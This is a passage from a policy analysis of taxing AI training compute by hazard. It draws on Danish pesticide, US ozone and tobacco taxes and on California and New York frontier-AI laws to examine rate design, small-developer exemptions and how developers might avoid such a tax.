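From 2012 to 2014, the load sold fell by 71%, but the load used fell by only about 1%. Farmers had bought large stocks before the new tax began and then spent several years spraying them, and the agency sees a clear switch to less harmful products in use only from about 2018. Sales of lambda-cyhalothrin surged again in 2022, when farmers expected the 2023 change to raise its tax. An American-style tax on stocks would have solved only part of this problem, because it covers stocks held by dealers and manufacturers but not those held by farmers.

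By 2024, the load sold and the load used were both 43% below their 2011 levels. The agency's headline figure of 47% uses an older calculation for 2011. The tax did not cause the whole decline, since weather and the choice of crops also affect spraying, and some harmful products lost their approval.

*Evaluering af den omlagte pesticidafgift* (Nielsen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more cautious estimate, based on the spraying records of 1,900 farms. Between 2012 and 2017, the load per hectare fell by 16%, while the number of standard doses per hectare rose by 16%. The load per dose therefore fell by about 28%. Farmers were spraying more often with milder products, which is what a hazard-weighted tax should cause if it makes those products cheaper.

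The study had no untaxed group of farms for comparison, and 37% of the farms increased their load. But in a survey of almost 600 of the farmers, 46% said they had made major changes to the products they chose mainly because of prices, and 18% said they had changed products for other reasons. Nielsen and colleagues cautiously conclude that the tax reduced the load.

The tax may also have side effects that the load score does not measure. If most farmers switch to the same few cheap products, weeds and insects can become resistant to them. The Nordic Council of Ministers reports that this happened with one family of weedkillers that a similar Norwegian tax had made cheaper, though how far the resistance spread is poorly documented.

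### Why the rates worked for chemicals

A pound of CFC-12 does about the same damage to the ozone layer no matter who releases it, and better refrigerators don't change that. The hazard is stable enough that the U.S. Code still lists the same ozone-depletion factors as in 1993. An AI model, however, can become more dangerous without changing, as AlphaFold would if AI agents let far more people use it.

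Pesticide scores are less stable than ozone factors. After 2013, Danish officials updated the health classification of many products, which raised the load of weedkillers in particular. This did little to weaken the tax, because farmers buy pesticides every year and pay the new rate on the next purchase, whereas a developer pays a training tax only once. Stockpiling is also a bigger problem for a training tax, because a model trained the day before the tax begins is never used up, while Danish farmers eventually used up the pesticides they had bought early.

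The ozone tax also started from a hazard measure that scientists and governments had already accepted. The measure's factors range from 0.1 to 10, so the most harmful chemical on the list is rated 100 times as destructive as the mildest. AI has no such accepted measure, and plausible estimates of a single biological model's hazard can also differ by a factor of 100.

Denmark faced a small version of this problem with pesticides made from living microbes. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Load tax related to plant protection products* explains that officials can't calculate a load for them, so their makers pay a flat 3% of the product's value. The flat rate works because the agency considers their load limited. A low flat rate would be harder to defend for AI models, whose unknown hazards may be large.

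Chemicals are also easy to weigh, and training compute can similarly be counted, at least roughly. But pounds measure how much of the harmful substance exists, while FLOP measure how much work went into making the model. A tax on FLOP is more like a tax on CFCs based on the electricity used to make them. It doesn't rise when people make a million copies of the model, whereas the tax on CFC-12 rises in proportion to the number of pounds.

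Modifying a chemical usually requires a factory, and if the result is another taxed chemical, the manufacturer owes tax based on the new chemical's ozone-depletion factor. But people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards without a factory, and a tax office could not assign the modified copy its own hazard factor without knowing it existed.

The ozone tax had to distinguish between users because a CFC that leaks from a car does harm, while one that a factory uses up does not. The law therefore exempts buyers who use up the chemical and lets the IRS require them to register. By contrast, a vaccine researcher and an attacker can download the same protein model, and neither use destroys the model or leaves a record for an inspector.

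A hazard-weighted tax also needs a way to add new products. The US Superfund tax, which Congress created in 1980 to help clean up hazardous waste, covers 42 chemicals named in the law. Congress based each chemical's rate on its concentration at waste sites. A separate list covers imported substances made with those chemicals, and companies can petition the Treasury to add or remove entries. Chemists can settle a petition by working out which chemicals went into the substance and in what proportions. A similar process for AI would have to handle more than a thousand biological models, and knowing what went into a model would not tell officials how dangerous it was.

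Hazardous training datasets are more like chemicals than models are, because a dataset's contents stay the same. But a very small dataset can be among the most dangerous, so a tax office would still have no unit as useful as the pound to multiply the tax rate by.

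## The 2009 US tobacco tax and the relabelling that followed

The ozone tax could safely charge different rates for CFC-12 and CFC-113 because a chemist can tell them apart. But in 2009, Congress set very different rates for two kinds of loose tobacco that had no agreed physical difference, and many manufacturers quickly moved to the kind with the lower rate.

### Two rates for nearly the same tobacco

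Until 2009, the federal tax on both roll-your-own cigarette tobacco and pipe tobacco was $1.10 a pound. From 1 April that year, a law on children's health insurance raised it to $24.78 for roll-your-own tobacco and $2.83 for pipe tobacco. Congress was partly responding to concerns that smokers were using roll-your-own tobacco as a cheap substitute for factory-made cigarettes, according to *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

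The tax code distinguished the two products by appearance, type, packaging and labelling, but not by moisture, sugar or the width of the cut. This hardly mattered while the two were taxed at the same rate.

GAO approached 15 pipe-tobacco manufacturers, and three agreed to talk. All three had switched from roll-your-own to pipe tobacco to stay competitive. One had changed the cut but admitted that there was no real difference between the two, and a representative of another said the tax was the only difference they knew of. One manufacturer printed codes such as MRD and CML on its pipe tobacco, to suggest Marlboro Red and Camel Light.

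A carton of 200 hand-made cigarettes takes about 0.41 pounds of tobacco, so the switch saves

0.41 pounds × ($24.78 − $2.83) ≈ $9

Some shops installed machines that could make a carton of cigarettes from pipe tobacco in under ten minutes. GAO's staff made a carton in Maryland for about $25, half the price of discount cigarettes nearby.

### How sales and revenue moved

The table compares the last full fiscal year before the change with 2011.

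| Product | Tax from April 2009 | Sales in 2008 | Sales in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-your-own tobacco | $24.78 a pound | 19.7 million pounds | 5.2 million pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | $2.83 a pound | 3.2 million pounds | 30.5 million pounds |
| Small cigars | $50.33 per thousand | 5.3 billion | 0.8 billion |
| Large cigars | 52.75% of the maker's price, up to $402.60 per thousand | 4.8 billion | 10.3 billion |

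The higher tax did not reduce combined sales of loose tobacco, which rose by more than half. Another law may have raised sales of pipe tobacco and cigars a little. From June 2009, it let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes and roll-your-own tobacco but not yet pipe tobacco or cigars, which were therefore exempt from the agency's ban on most flavours. But the shift began earlier, as soon as the new tax rates took effect.

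Cigar manufacturers had to make their product slightly heavier. The law distinguishes small cigars from large ones only by weight, and the threshold is three pounds per thousand. Many small cigars already weighed almost that much, so a manufacturer could turn them into large cigars by packing the tobacco more tightly on the same machines. For cigars that sold at $50 per thousand, this cut the tax per thousand from $50.33 to $26.38. Before 2009, small cigars were taxed less than large ones, at $1.83 against $10.36.

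GAO estimated that the two shifts cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011. It projected what sales would have been if nobody had switched products, assuming that a 10% price rise reduces demand by 3% to 6%. The Treasury objected to calling this a loss of revenue, and revenue from loose tobacco did rise about ninefold, but the estimate compares actual revenue with what the new rates could have raised. It leaves out smokers who moved from factory-made cigarettes to pipe tobacco, so it is probably too low.

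GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2019) put the cumulative loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. By 2024, roll-your-own tobacco made up only 5% of the loose-tobacco market and large cigars 98% of the cigar market, according to GAO's *Tobacco Taxes* (2025). Congress had still not closed the gaps between the rates.

### The search for a definition

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), the part of the Treasury that collects these taxes, already knew that tobacco categories caused problems. After receiving three petitions for new rules to distinguish little cigars from cigarettes, TTB had proposed such rules in *Tax Classification of Cigars and Cigarettes* (2006).

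In June 2009, TTB required packages of pipe tobacco to say "pipe tobacco" wherever the brand name appeared and to suggest no other use. Several companies complained that this would not stop anyone from mislabelling roll-your-own tobacco. TTB's *Standards for Pipe Tobacco and Roll-Your-Own Tobacco; Request for Public Comment* (2010) therefore asked for physical tests that would be objective, enforceable and hard to get around.

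Altadis, which makes and imports pipe tobacco, proposed that a product should count as pipe tobacco only if it passed at least one of five tests. These included a sugar content of at least 18%, a moisture content above 22% and a cut wider than an eighth of an inch. Top Tobacco, which makes roll-your-own tobacco, replied that smokers could roll tobacco of that width or grind it finer with a kitchen appliance. CStore Decisions' *Pipe Versus RYO Tobacco* (2010) reports that the Pipe Tobacco Council, a trade group, wanted a minimum width of only a sixteenth of an inch. All these companies had a financial interest in the definition.

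TTB reopened the question in *Standards for Pipe Tobacco and Roll-Your-Own Tobacco; Request for Public Comment* (2011), citing laboratory tests of tobacco from shops in Maryland, but drew no conclusion from them. The bureau's list of proposed rules, *Tobacco*, was last updated in March 2024 and contains no later proposal on the subject.

In September 2010, the Treasury ruled that a shop that let customers use a cigarette-making machine was a cigarette manufacturer, which would have made the shop subject to federal permit and tax requirements. RYO Machine Rental, which made the machines, sued, and in December a federal judge in Ohio blocked the ruling while the case continued. Eighteen months after the Treasury's ruling, the case was on appeal and more shops had machines. A developer who disputed an AI model's category could benefit from a similar delay. Even if the government eventually won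 the tax, the developer could have published the model's weights long before then.

### Notches and where to draw a line

The three-pound line for cigars is what economists call a *notch*, a point where a small change in a product or its label causes a jump in the tax owed. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) measured how manufacturers respond to the notches in the US Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4.

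If manufacturers ignored the notches, about as many models would fall just above them as just below. Of 249 models next to a notch, 150 were on the lower-tax side and 99 on the higher-tax side. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a thousand. Light trucks and more efficient cars, which don't owe the tax, showed no such pattern. A manufacturer can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon by adding a spoiler, using a slicker lubricant or reprogramming the engine. Sallee and Slemrod calculated that these small adjustments made society worse off overall.

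Sometimes a tax leads to a new product. Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod (2017), in *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, call this *tax-driven product innovation*. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. American companies made arrows 17.9 inches long to avoid a tax that started at 18 inches.

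Governments still tax products by characteristics such as weight or length because new products keep appearing, and a rule based on characteristics can cover products that did not exist when the law was written. Gillitzer and colleagues show that a government able to set a separate rate for every possible product would never want a notch, meaning a sudden jump in the rate, because a steep but continuous rise would work better. With only a few rates available, some notch is usually worth having. The gap between the rates should be smaller if many people would cross the line to avoid the higher rate. The line should go where few people would want to cross it, for example at a combination of features that buyers dislike.

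Carmakers had to do engineering work to qualify for a lower tax, while tobacco companies needed to do little more than relabel their product as pipe tobacco. That probably helps explain why a much larger share of the tobacco market switched to the lower-taxed category.

### Diluting a biological model with text

Suppose a law multiplies the tax rate by 100 for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, the undefined word in the 2023 executive order. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a biological model trained with 10^23 FLOP owes

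$100,000 × 100 = $10 million

The developer then trains the model on ordinary text, using slightly more than another 10^23 FLOP. Biology now accounts for just under half of the compute, so the ordinary rate applies to all of it:

2 × 10^23 FLOP × $1 per 10^18 FLOP = $200,000

At the earlier rental estimate of $3.30 per 10^18 FLOP, the extra compute costs the developer about $330,000 and saves $9.8 million in tax. The text may make the model slightly worse at biology, or more useful because it can answer questions in English. The model has still learned from all the same sequences, so there is little reason to think it is safer.

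Whether dilution pays depends on the multiplier and on the biological share at which the higher rate begins. If the multiplier is m, the cutoff share is s, and compute costs k times as much as the ordinary tax on it, a developer who starts with only biological data gains from dilution when

m > 1/s + k × (1/s − 1)

The training run must grow to 1/s times its original size to bring the biological share down to the cutoff. The first term is the ordinary tax on that larger run, and the second is the cost of the added compute. In the example, k is 3.3.

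| Cutoff for the higher rate | Multiplier above which dilution pays |
|---|---|
| 50% biological | 5.3 |
| 10% biological | 40 |
| 4% biological | 104 |
| 1% biological | 427 |

With a multiplier of 100, a cutoff of 4% would make dilution unprofitable, but it would also apply to general models trained on a lot of biology. If a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP had a biological share of 5%, its tax would jump from $100 million to $10 billion. The developer would presumably cut the share to just under 4%. That would still allow almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP of biological training at the ordinary rate, more than Evo 2's entire training run.

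### Other ways to change a model's category

A developer of a cybersecurity model may be able to avoid a higher tax by relabelling the model, without diluting anything. With a multiplier of 100 for cyber models, the $900 tax estimated earlier for Antares, Cisco's small model for finding flawed files, would become $90,000. Registering it as a coding model would bring the tax back to $900 at no cost. Most of the data is computer code under either label, so officials would have to decide what the model was for. TTB faced the same kind of decision with pipe tobacco, because the tax code's test was whether the tobacco was "suitable for use and likely to be offered" for pipes.

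If the law exempted small training runs, developers could avoid the tax by splitting a large run into several small ones. With an exemption for runs below 10^22 FLOP, for example, the developer of the 10^23 FLOP biological model could stop after 9 × 10^21 FLOP, save the parameters and resume the next day as a new run. Twelve such runs would finish the model, and the tax would fall from $10 million to nothing. Stopping and restarting need not affect the model's quality.

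The developer could also train twelve small models separately and merge them, for example by averaging their parameters. The merged model would probably be weaker, because each small model would have to learn the same basic patterns from less training.

Merging creates a bigger problem if the law counts all the training behind the finished model. A developer could merge the biological model with a free open-weight language model that somebody else trained with 10^24 FLOP, if the two designs were compatible. Only about 9% of the training behind the finished model would then be biological. The developer would owe $100,000 on its own training and would not have to pay for any text training. Continuing to train the open-weight model on biological data would have the same effect on the tax without the technical difficulty of merging.

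Cigar manufacturers who added weight broke no law, and GAO reports that the Treasury had no authority to recover the lost tax. A developer who added text would be in the same position unless the AI tax law said otherwise. Some developers would still refuse to add text, especially universities, which publish their methods and have reputations to protect. They would pay far more tax than competitors who added it.

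### Remedies and what they cost honest developers

*Graduated rates*, such as the earlier blended rate that multiplies only the tax on biological compute, would make dilution unprofitable. The diluted model would owe

$200,000 × (0.5 + 100 × 0.5) = $10.1 million

Adding text would therefore raise the tax by $100,000. Honest developers would have to record how much compute they spent on each kind of data, and would pay extra even for harmless sequences. The law would still need to define biological data, since a developer could rewrite laboratory measurements as English sentences.

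Companies can reduce their tax even when the rate has no jump. The large-cigar tax rises smoothly with the manufacturer's price, up to a cap. Treasury officials told GAO that some companies began selling cigars to a middleman at a low price, paying tax on that price, and the middleman then added a large markup. The average taxed price fell from $244 to $189 per thousand after 2009, though probably in part because cheap small cigars moved into the category. An AI developer might similarly understate the biological share of its training, or buy a ready-trained biological part from a sister company in a country without the tax.

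*Anti-avoidance rules* would let officials disregard steps that a developer took mainly to reduce its tax. They could ignore the added text, or count together all the runs that contributed to a model. In the tobacco comments, Altadis asked TTB to classify a brand as roll-your-own tobacco if smokers had known it as that before 2009. The Pipe Tobacco Council proposed a *rebuttable presumption*, a classification that stands unless the taxpayer disproves it. Officials could similarly presume that the successor to a biological model is also biological.

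Such rules would create uncertainty for developers with good reasons to mix data. A team that combines text and protein sequences so that scientists can ask questions in English would have to prove its motives, perhaps years later, with $9.8 million at stake. A rule that added training runs together would be more predictable, but anyone who built on someone else's model would need that model's training records, which may not exist. A rule based on earlier products would also miss new companies.

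*Advance rulings* would reduce the uncertainty. The developer would describe the planned training to the tax office, which would give a binding answer before the training began. The Pipe Tobacco Council suggested a similar process for new pipe tobaccos, in which makers would send TTB a sample and a reason for the classification.

The main drawback of asking for a ruling is delay. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 256 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10^23 FLOP. Keeping them idle for a month while waiting for a ruling would cost about $740,000, more than twice the cost of the training run. A developer could apply before renting the chips, but would still start a month later and might have to reveal its plans. Developers also change their data during training, which could make the ruling invalid. Rulings can also help people avoid the tax. Cigar companies asked the Treasury for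 advice on several arrangements for lowering their tax, and it had not decided whether all of them were legal.

A *broad default category* would apply the high rate to every model unless its developer proved that it qualified for the ordinary rate. Altadis's five tests worked this way, because tobacco that failed all of them would have counted as roll-your-own tobacco. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group, suggested applying the higher rate to any loose tobacco made mainly from two common types of leaf. A default like this makes relabelling harder because a new name alone would not qualify a product for the lower rate.

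For AI, the default would put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. A student who fine-tuned a poetry model with 10^21 FLOP would owe $100,000 instead of $1,000 until the tax office accepted that it was a poetry model. The developer of a large chatbot would have to show that trillions of words from the internet contained too little biology or security research to matter. An honest developer of a coding model might never be able to prove that the model was useless for cyberattacks.

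GAO recommended the simpler solution of taxing both kinds of loose tobacco at the same rate. In a 2025 report, it estimated that raising the pipe-tobacco rate to $24.78 would bring in at least $1.5 billion more over five years. Equal rates make sense for close substitutes, but a biological model and a chatbot are not close substitutes, and they can need very different amounts of compute to become dangerous. Taxing every FLOP at the ordinary rate would reduce the tax on the biological model to $100,000, while using the higher rate would raise the tax on a general model trained with 10^26 FLOP to $10 billion.

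## California's revenue threshold and the exemption of small developers

Cigar manufacturers lowered their tax by making cigars heavier. An AI developer might avoid a tax altogether by staying small, because governments often exempt small taxpayers. California and New York already treat large AI developers differently from small ones, although neither state taxes compute.

### Who counts as a large developer

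California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer adds later. Anyone who trains such a model is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

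All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise those assessments with each release, and regularly report to the state on risks from models they use internally.

The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the revenue test replaced an earlier one based on compute. The act also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a state computing consortium. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the attorney general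 can seek civil penalties only from large ones.

The next table applies California's definitions to six invented developers. One of them, a university laboratory, uses as much compute as it took to train RoseTTAFold, an open model that predicts protein structures. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $10,000.

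| Invented developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | Status under SB 53 | Tax at the example rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $10 billion | Large frontier developer | $200 million |
| New AI laboratory | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $50 million | Frontier developer | $200 million |
| Efficient AI company | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | $10 billion | Not covered | $80 million |
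| Biology start-up | 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | Not covered | $1 million |
| Volunteers modifying open weights | 10^21 FLOP | None | Not covered | $1,000 |
| University laboratory | 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | $3 billion (whole university) | Not covered | $370 |

The biology start-up has trained a model about as large as ESM3, but SB 53 would not apply unless it used over a hundred times as much compute. Even then, a model that works only with proteins might not count as a foundation model, which must be adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The volunteers are not covered even if the model they modified took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, because California, like New York, counts only the compute that the developer itself uses.

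There are real examples of the efficient AI company. Based on the figure backslashN quotes, most of the 2026 Claude models used too little compute to count as frontier models in either state, regardless of Anthropic's revenue.

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also found that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, which may require more legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider how simple they are, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply. Revenue and compute meet these criteria fairly well, but a test of how dangerous a model is would meet them badly, since nobody can run it until the model exists.

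### Why taxes usually exempt the smallest payers

Some costs of collecting a tax hardly depend on how much the taxpayer owes. The tax office has to register each taxpayer, process the return and sometimes audit it, and the taxpayer has to keep records and fill in forms. For a very small taxpayer, these costs can exceed the tax.

Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, studied how much a business should sell before it has to register for value-added tax, a tax on sales that most countries use. When the sizes of firms are fixed, the best threshold balances tax revenue against the costs of collection.

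The same reasoning works for a compute tax. Suppose each taxpayer costs the tax office $1,000 a year and spends $2,000 on its own paperwork. Suppose also that a dollar of revenue is worth $1.20 to the public, because raising it through other taxes would do 20 cents of economic damage. The tax itself moves money from the developer to the government, so the gain is only the extra 20 cents on each dollar:

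net gain = 0.20 × tax owed − (1.20 × $1,000 + $2,000)

The costs add up to $3,200, so the gain is zero when the tax owed is $16,000. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a developer owes that much at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Taxing the established AI company would produce a net gain of about $40 million. Taxing the university laboratory would raise $370 and leave the public more than $3,100 worse off.

These costs are invented, but the answer is close to a published estimate for a different tax. *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. VAT* (Brashares, Knittel and colleagues, 2014) found that a 10% American VAT should exempt businesses with taxable sales below $200,000. A business at that threshold would owe $20,000 minus the VAT on its purchases.

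A de minimis exemption at 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP would lose the government very little revenue. If a thousand laboratories each trained a model like RoseTTAFold, they would owe $370,000 in total, and collecting it would cost $3 million.

### When small developers can cause large harm

The calculation above values a tax only for the money it raises. A corrective tax is also supposed to reduce harm, so the formula needs another term:

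net gain = harm avoided + 0.20 × tax owed − $3,200

The exemption would still make sense if harm were proportional to compute, because the new term would then be tiny for the smallest developers. But some biological models and modified copies may be dangerous despite their low compute. Suppose the university laboratory's model has an expected harm of $10 million. If taxing it had even a 1-in-1,000 chance of persuading the laboratory to leave out the dangerous data, the expected benefit would be $10,000, about three times the cost of collection.

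Ending the exemption would do almost nothing by itself, because the laboratory would very likely pay the $370 tax and carry on. The exemption matters only if the law also sets a much higher rate for dangerous models. With a multiplier of 1,000, it would save the laboratory $370,000.

Small firms in other industries have done more harm than their size would suggest. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) describes how China decided to close small businesses that caused a vastly disproportionate share of its water pollution. In the United States, some production shifted to new small plants that inspectors rarely visited, which apparently made air quality worse. Firms may do more harm because they are exempt, and the exemption also draws harmful activity towards them.

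In Kaplow's model, the best policy can be to exempt no firms, however much compliance costs them. Some firms do more harm than their products are worth, and compliance costs help push them out of the market.

The model also gives a reason to tolerate some firms that shrink to escape a rule. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units, each of which causes $1 of harm. It then cuts production to 40 units to become exempt and stops using its pollution controls, which raises the harm to $2 per unit. Total harm still falls from $100 to $80.

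A chatbot developer who uses less compute to stay exempt will usually produce a weaker model. The developer of a protein model, however, could shrink its training run by dropping bacterial and plant proteins from the training data while keeping every viral protein. The resulting model might be less useful to most scientists but just as dangerous.

### The burden on start-ups and universities

Defenders of compute thresholds argue that small developers would fare far worse if regulators instead tested every new model for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, calls universal testing "a death knell for many startups", because only the largest companies could afford the tests. The article accepts that such testing might catch some dangerous models that a threshold misses, but it would also require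 thousands of evaluations of models that were never likely to be dangerous. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

There is some evidence that regulation hurts small firms more than large ones. In work for the Mercatus Center, an American research centre that favours free markets, Chambers and co-authors found that a 10% increase in regulatory restrictions on an industry was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no significant change in the number of large ones. This is a correlation across ordinary regulations, so it doesn't show what compulsory testing would do to AI start-ups.

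A tax at a single rate would require only a count of operations, with no testing. Faivre and Cen argue that even small firms can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team, whereas AI-specific regulation may require them to hire one. This seems right for the biology start-up, which presumably has an accountant and could get a record of its chip use from a cloud provider. It is less convincing for the volunteers, who may have no accountant, bank account or legal existence as a group.

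The advantage also shrinks if the tax rate depends on the training data. The start-up would then have to work out how much compute it used on each kind of sequence and whether any kind belonged in a hazardous category, which an ordinary accountant couldn't do.

Critics mainly object that the exempt developers make many of the dangerous models that need little compute. Moulange and colleagues call compute controls an impractical way to prevent the misuse of biological design tools, which often come from academic and start-up laboratories. RoseTTAFold's training compute was far below even the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for biological models.

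Their paper also supports exempting these developers. Tracking so many of them would cost a regulator more, and they often lack the money and expertise for precautions such as strong cybersecurity, so rules designed for large companies could stifle useful research.

Both sides could accept a rule that placed heavy burdens on only a few small developers. Suppose a full evaluation costs $100,000. Evaluating all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's collection would cost about $120 million. Evaluating only the 13 tools that the 2025 risk index placed in its highest band would cost $1.3 million. But specialists had to rate 57 leading tools to find those 13, and new tools keep appearing. Choosing which small developers to burden is a form of testing, although it can be much cheaper than evaluating every model.

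### Revenue, compute or both

A tax law could exempt developers with little revenue, developers that use little compute, or some combination of the two. The table uses the ordinary tax rate, California's $500 million revenue threshold, and the compute threshold of 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP from the worked example.

| Developer | Low revenue exempts | Low compute exempts | Either exempts | Only both together exempt |
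|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| New AI laboratory | $0 | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |
| Efficient AI company | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Biology start-up | $0 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Volunteer group | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| University laboratory | $370 | $0 | $0 | $370 |

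Revenue is a poor basis for exemptions from a compute tax. At the earlier rental estimate, the new AI laboratory's training run would cost about $660 million. A company that can raise that much from investors is hardly small, but it would owe nothing because it has sold little so far. The university laboratory would have to file a return for $370 because the rest of the university takes in $3 billion. New York avoids the second problem by exempting universities separately.

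Revenue thresholds also create a large notch. A company with $499 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP the next year and owe nothing. If it signed another $2 million contract in December, it could owe $200 million, so it would have a strong reason to postpone the contract until January. A fast-growing company could also bring its largest training run forward, because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

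These problems matter less under the existing laws, where revenue determines who has to write plans and reports. A company that stays below California's threshold avoids some paperwork, not a $200 million bill. New York does charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, but that share is likely to be far less than $200 million.

A compute threshold suits a compute tax better than a revenue threshold does. The law could also replace the exemption with an allowance, so that every developer's first 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP each year went untaxed. A developer's bill would then not jump when it crossed the threshold. Each large developer would save $16,000, which is trivial compared with what it owes.

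The volunteers and the university laboratory would owe at most $370 under any of these rules, so the choice between revenue and compute matters mainly for well-funded AI companies and for start-ups as large as ESM3's developer.

### Losing the exemption for hazardous work

The law could exempt small developers unless their models belonged to a listed category, such as models trained on data in the most hazardous levels of Bloomfield and colleagues' classification. A laboratory that studied plant proteins would still not have to file. A laboratory that trained a model like RoseTTAFold entirely on listed data, with a multiplier of 1,000, would owe $370,000.

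This is the only size rule considered here that covers dangerous models needing little compute. The laboratory would owe a tax of 37 times the cost of training. Most research groups would abandon the project or change the data, but the volunteers would probably not know that the list of datasets existed. A decision by officials to add a dataset to the list would matter much more than the tax rate.

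*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions and Corrective Taxes* (Kaplow 2013) describes a policy that does not depend on firm size. The government sets one tax for firms that adopt safety measures and a higher one for firms that do not, with each tax equal to the harm that remains, and firms choose whether to adopt the measures.

Suppose a protein model would cause $1 million of expected harm if its developer published it freely, and $300,000 if only approved researchers could use it. Running the approval system costs $100,000. If the developer had to pay for the expected harm, it would choose the system, because it would then pay $400,000 rather than $1 million. A developer whose model caused only $1,000 of expected harm would pay the $1,000 and skip the system. Both would make the right choice without officials having to decide which developers count as small.

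In Kaplow's model, the government knows how much harm a unit of output causes with and without the safety measures, but officials don't have these figures for biological AI models.

### Registration at a zero rate

A developer taxed at a *zero rate* owes nothing but, unlike an exempt developer, still files a return. A short return could give the model's training compute, the broad type of data, and whether the developer has published the weights.

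The information would be useful because Epoch AI could find or estimate training compute for so few biological models. With better records, researchers could begin to compare compute with measured capabilities, and officials would know whom to contact if a type of model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. If each return cost the developer and the tax office a combined $300, registering all 1,196 models would cost about $360,000.

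Existing laws give governments the least information about small developers. New York requires disclosure statements only from large developers. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below its threshold.

Penalties would have to be much lower than New York's. The law firm Davis Polk reports that large developers there can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to keep a current disclosure on file. At that rate, a student who owed no tax but registered a harmless model a month late would face a $30,000 penalty.

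Registration would not deter anyone by itself. People who planned to misuse a model would not register it, and anonymous volunteers might not either. The records would mostly cover honest developers, but those developers make nearly all the models that others might later misuse.

### Grants for academic work

A government could also tax everyone and give universities grants to offset the tax, but the effect would depend on how it calculated the grants. If the grant repaid whatever tax a laboratory owed, the tax would give the laboratory no reason to use less hazardous data. If the grant equalled the tax on the project the laboratory had planned, researchers could propose a hazardous project, collect $370,000, and then do a safer one.

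A fixed grant would avoid both problems. Suppose every protein laboratory received $20,000 a year regardless of its data. A laboratory that used no hazardous data would have money left over, and one that used a little would still save tax by using less. The established AI company's $200 million tax bill could fund 10,000 such grants. But a laboratory with a good reason to study dangerous viruses might owe far more than its grant, and would then have to apply for more money and wait for a committee to decide.

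Grants could be given as computing time. SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The operator of such a cluster could count each laboratory's FLOP and file its compute-tax returns, which would remove most of the paperwork. This would not help start-ups and volunteers who used their own chips.

### Splitting a business to stay small

Any exemption based on size gives developers a reason to split into smaller companies. SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's *affiliates*, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. If a company with $2 billion in revenue set up a subsidiary with no sales to train its models, the subsidiary would still count as large. New York uses the same definition.

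The rule depends on control, so it would not cover every close relationship. A technology company could give chips and money to an independent research group in return for early access to the group's models. The group might have low revenue, and the company would not control it, so a revenue exemption would apply. Many such partnerships have good scientific reasons, and a tax office would struggle to tell which ones existed to avoid tax.

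Developers could also exploit a compute exemption by splitting a training run between companies. Seven companies could share a run of 10^23 FLOP without any of them exceeding the limit of 1.6 × 10^22. An affiliate rule would add their compute together if one person owned all seven, but not if they had different owners.

New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A tax law with similar wording could treat the seven companies as a single developer if officials could prove that they had a common plan. That wording would not apply if the first company published its parameters and six others independently decided to continue the training. Open-weight developers often build on each other's models in this way without any thought of tax.

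## Why a price may fail to prevent catastrophic misuse

The multipliers and exemptions described so far assume that developers will avoid dangerous work if it costs them enough. A tax may not deter them reliably enough when the danger is that someone will use a model to cause a catastrophe. The main alternatives are limits, licences, lawsuits and insurance, and economists have long studied when each works better than a price.

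### When a limit works better than a tax

If officials knew exactly what each training run was worth to its developer and how much harm it would do, they could get the same result by taxing the runs or limiting them. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out which method leads to smaller losses when officials have to guess what an activity is worth.

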